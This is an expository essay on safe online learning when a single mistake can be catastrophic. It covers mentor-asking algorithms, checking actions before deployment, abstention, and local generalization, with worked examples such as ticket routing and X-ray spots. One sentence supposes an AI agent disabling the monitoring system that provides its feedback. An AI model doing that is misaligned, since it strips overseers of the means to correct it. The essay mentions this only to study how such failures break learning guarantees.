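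In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a car crash. They point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful.

### Freezing a learner that can still make mistakes

An online guarantee covers a system's performance over a whole sequence while corrections keep arriving. Suppose the larger router has made 15 of its 21 possible mistakes when the company freezes it. If it had kept learning, it could have made at most six more. The frozen router has no such limit, because it will misroute the same type of ticket every time one arrives. If the traffic changes, it may be wrong about nearly everything.

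The company could avoid this by having the router make all its mistakes during training. After 21 mistakes, only the right rule would remain, and the company could safely freeze the router whatever tickets came later. This isn't feasible for a large neural network, because nobody knows its exact bound and the company would have to find every input on which the model errs. The remaining mistakes may therefore occur at any time after deployment.

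When a single mistake is catastrophic, learning from it comes too late to prevent the harm. A mistake may even prevent later correction, for instance if an AI agent disables the monitoring system that provides its feedback. A bound that assumes feedback after every round then no longer applies.

For ordinary errors, continued learning is better. If 50 customers a day send a type of ticket that the frozen router gets wrong, it makes 18,250 mistakes in a year, while a router that keeps learning makes at most six. At one unit each, the frozen router's mistakes do about 1.8% as much harm as one fire. Continued learning is therefore worthwhile unless it raises the yearly chance of a fire by more than about 1.8 percentage points. It might raise that chance, because a company can test a frozen model for as long as it likes but has to check every update before release. It might also lower the chance,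 if the model learns from minor incidents that resemble a dangerous one.

A guarantee about average performance can still help prevent catastrophes if the company applies it to testing. Suppose a second model searches a simulated environment for inputs that would make the router fail catastrophically. If it misses a flaw in 10% of searches, the company can search again, so the chance of catastrophe need not be 10%. But the misses could all come in a row, so if the searcher's mistake bound allows 1,000 more misses, the company needs 1,001 searches that find nothing before it can rule out a flaw. The argument also requires that some hypothesis in the searcher's class can find such flaws, and that the searcher gets feedback when it misses one.

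In a comment on paulfchristiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2019), Rohin Shah is unsure whether developers need to target catastrophes explicitly. He suggests that even a system with low capability would know enough to avoid them in practice if it were corrigible (accepted correction). This is plausible for obvious dangers such as a burning battery, but less so for dangers the system doesn't recognize.

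### Checking an action before taking it

A learner can sometimes observe a catastrophic choice without causing any harm. *Online Learning 2*, which describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives a bandit learner an exploration phase in which it may choose catastrophic actions, because they are simulated or because people only evaluate them. The learner then moves to a deployment phase. A later version of the model mixes the two phases and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks. Each round has five steps:

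1. The learner sets a probability for choosing each action, and a probability b of checking that action if chosen.
2. The adversary sets each action's reward R, between 0 and 1, and its probability of catastrophe C.
3. The learner draws an action.
4. With probability b, the round is an exploration step. The learner observes R and C for that action but earns nothing.
5. Otherwise, the round is a deployment step. The learner earns the payoff but observes nothing.

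The payoff is R − C/τ, where the risk tolerance τ may be as small as 10^−20. Payoffs can then be as low as −10^20, which would make the usual Exp3 bound useless. The learner therefore caps C/τ at z and runs Exp3 on R − min(C/τ, z), which never falls below −z.

The cap is safe only if the learner never deploys an action whose expected loss from catastrophe, C/τ, exceeds z. The learner therefore checks each action with probability at least C/(zτ), or always if this ratio is 1 or more. Suppose τ is 1 in a million and z is 10. An action with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe has an expected loss of 10, so the learner always checks it and never deploys it. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is 1, and the learner checks the action at least 10% of the time.

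Since the learner doesn't know C in advance, the model assumes that the learner has overestimates of the required checking probabilities, and that their sum is at most a constant factor larger than the correct sum. The model also assumes that one action never risks catastrophe. Without such an action, even the best choice might need constant checking.

With z = T^(1/6) and a minimum checking probability of T^(−1/6), both the regret and the number of exploration steps are of order T^(5/6), however small τ is. The cap multiplies the regret by T^(1/6), and dividing by the checking probability multiplies it by T^(1/6) again, so Exp3's usual √T regret becomes T^(1/6 + 1/6 + 1/2) = T^(5/6). The number of exploration steps is of order T/z, which is also T^(5/6).

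This rate is very slow. With two actions, exact risk estimates and 95% confidence, the regret bound for a million rounds is about 1.1 million, while a learner that always chose the safe action would have a regret of at most one million. The bound falls to 10% of the number of rounds only after about a trillion rounds. However, the proof is loose, and a rate closer to T^(2/3) may be possible.

The two assumptions are also hard to meet. A ticket router can pass any ticket to a person, but a self-driving car on a motorway may have no safe action, since stopping can also kill. Reliable risk estimates require a lot of data. To be 95% confident that an action's risk is below 1 in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 trials without a catastrophe in each kind of situation where the risk might differ.

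### Asking a mentor

A learner that can't test actions safely can't succeed by trial and error alone. Plaut and colleagues note that any untried action might lead to excellent or disastrous results, and the learner has no way to predict which. They therefore let the learner ask a mentor and rely on the assumption that similar inputs call for similar actions.

In each round, the learner either acts on its own or asks the mentor and copies the action the mentor demonstrates. The payoff μ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The learner never observes μ, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

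Small risks accumulate in a product. A risk of 0.01% per round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds, so it is not enough for average regret to approach zero. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the learner's, and they require total regret to approach zero as T grows. This is possible because the learner knows T in advance and can be more careful from the start when T is larger.

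The assumption about similar inputs is called local generalization. If the mentor would take action a at input x and action a′ at input x′, then for some constant c,

|μ(x, a) − μ(x, a′)| ≤ c · (distance between x and x′).

Copying the mentor's answer from a nearby input is then almost as safe as asking again.

These two aids are still not enough for every class of mentor. In Plaut and colleagues' counterexample, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the mentor is always safe. They divide the range into equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is safe at the edges of a section and riskiest in the middle. Suppose that c = 1 and a learner asks 10,000 questions in a million rounds. With 100,000 sections, the learner asks no questions in at least 90,000 of them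 and is wrong about half the time there, or in about 450,000 rounds. The average risk per wrong action is 1 in 400,000, so the learner has only about a 32% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it asks 100,000 questions in 100 million rounds, a similar construction reduces that chance to about 2%.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor follows a rule from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The Littlestone dimension of the class must be finite. Alternatively, its VC dimension may be finite if the adversary can choose only a distribution for each input, and one that isn't too concentrated. The learner then works as follows:

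1. Hedge proposes an action, using a finite set of rules that approximates the class. To give Hedge feedback, the learner asks the mentor in a random share of rounds.
2. The learner looks through its stored answers for the most similar input at which the mentor chose the proposed action.
3. If that input is more than a distance r away, the learner asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

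Hedge limits the number of rounds in which the learner's action differs from the mentor's. The distance check limits the risk added by each such mistake to cr, so M mistakes add at most Mcr to the total risk. A mistake bound is useful again because cr is small. If cr is 0.0001, 21 mistakes add at most 0.21 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

Let n be the number of measurements that describe each input, and T the number of rounds. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, while the number of questions the learner asks grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner with one measurement per input asks a question in 10% of a million rounds. With 10 measurements, it asks in 72% of them, and halving the regret takes about two million times as many rounds.

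### A spot on an X-ray

Plaut and colleagues illustrate local generalization with medical images. If a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location probably is too. Suppose that copying an answer from one spot to another adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk per millimetre of difference in size. Copying the answer from the 3 mm spot to the 3.1 mm spot then adds at most 0.01 points, the same cr as above.

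If spots range from 0 to 30 mm, the software needs at most about 300 stored answers per action to have one within 0.1 mm of any spot. With three measurements of similar range, that number rises to the order of 300³, or 27 million. No radiologist could answer that many questions, although real scans may cover only a small part of the possible range.

The distance measure causes a more basic difficulty. Suppose two patients have identical 3 mm spots, but one has a history of cancer that the software doesn't use. The distance between the two cases is zero, so the software applies the first patient's answer to the second without asking. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the cases would place them far apart. The learner doesn't have to construct that description, but its distances must already separate cases with different risks, which is much of what a doctor spends years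 learning to do. Plaut and colleagues say it is an open question whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure distance suitably.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If a radiologist wrongly dismisses a dangerous spot once in 10,000 scans, the chance of no such error in 100,000 scans is about 0.005%, and software with zero regret would do no better. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps people should avoid the application.

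Finally, the mentor has to answer in time. A radiologist can often reply hours later without harm, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in the two seconds its driver takes to react.

### When actions have lasting effects

Unlike a decision about one patient in the X-ray example, which doesn't affect which patient comes next, a robot's actions affect the situations it faces later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to this case, where the robot is never reset and may be unable to recover from a bad situation.

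The new definition of regret compares the learner's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier definitions compare each action only with the alternatives in the situation the learner has already reached. By those definitions, a robot that drives off a bridge in the first round has almost no regret, because none of its later choices matter. Under the new definition, its regret includes the reward the mentor would have earned in every later round.

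If a learner's total added risk in the earlier model is at most ρ, its regret in the new model is at most (T + 1)ρ. In any round, being in worse situations than the mentor adds at most ρ to the regret on average, for a total of at most Tρ. Choosing worse actions in those situations adds at most another ρ in total. Since ρ approaches zero as T grows, so does the average regret per round.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to a logarithmic factor in the regret. With 10 measurements (n = 10) and a million rounds, the formula gives questions in about 53% of the rounds, ignoring constant factors. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs perfect distances. They expect that starting with recorded data would greatly reduce the number of questions. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut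 writes that researchers have widely studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs in image classification, but less so in systems that act.

### When no mentor is available

A learner without a mentor may still be able to abstain. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) bounds wrong answers and abstention errors separately. One of its algorithms abstains when the rules that would abstain hold more than a threshold share of the total weight. With a threshold of 10%, the bound on wrong answers includes a factor of about 1.1 (1/0.9), and the bound on abstention errors includes a factor of 10. At 50%, both factors are 2. A company can therefore lower the bound on wrong answers by accepting more abstentions, but the bound doesn't measure how much harm each wrong answer does.

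In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that can either abstain, which always earns 0, or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes gradually with distance from them. As in apple tasting, abstaining reveals nothing about what the policy would have earned.

Carelessly trying a policy even once can make the expected regret infinite. Suppose that an input's distance from familiar ones is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and that the policy's loss can be about as large as the distance. Each possibility adds about 1 to the expected loss, and there are infinitely many possibilities, so a learner that always tries the policy in the first round, as many bandit algorithms do, has an infinite expected loss.

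Liaw and Plaut's learner never uses the policy on inputs at a distance much greater than ln T, which is about 13.8 for a million rounds. It divides the closer inputs into small regions and tries the policy in each, stopping in any region where it finds that the policy does harm. For inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the learner's average regret approaches zero. No algorithm can guarantee this if every input is at distance T, because the learner has no safe way to find out whether the policy would help.

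The learner still makes mistakes within the trusted distance, but each does limited harm. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a given run length T, since a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. The model therefore doesn't cover harm that no amount of later success could offset.
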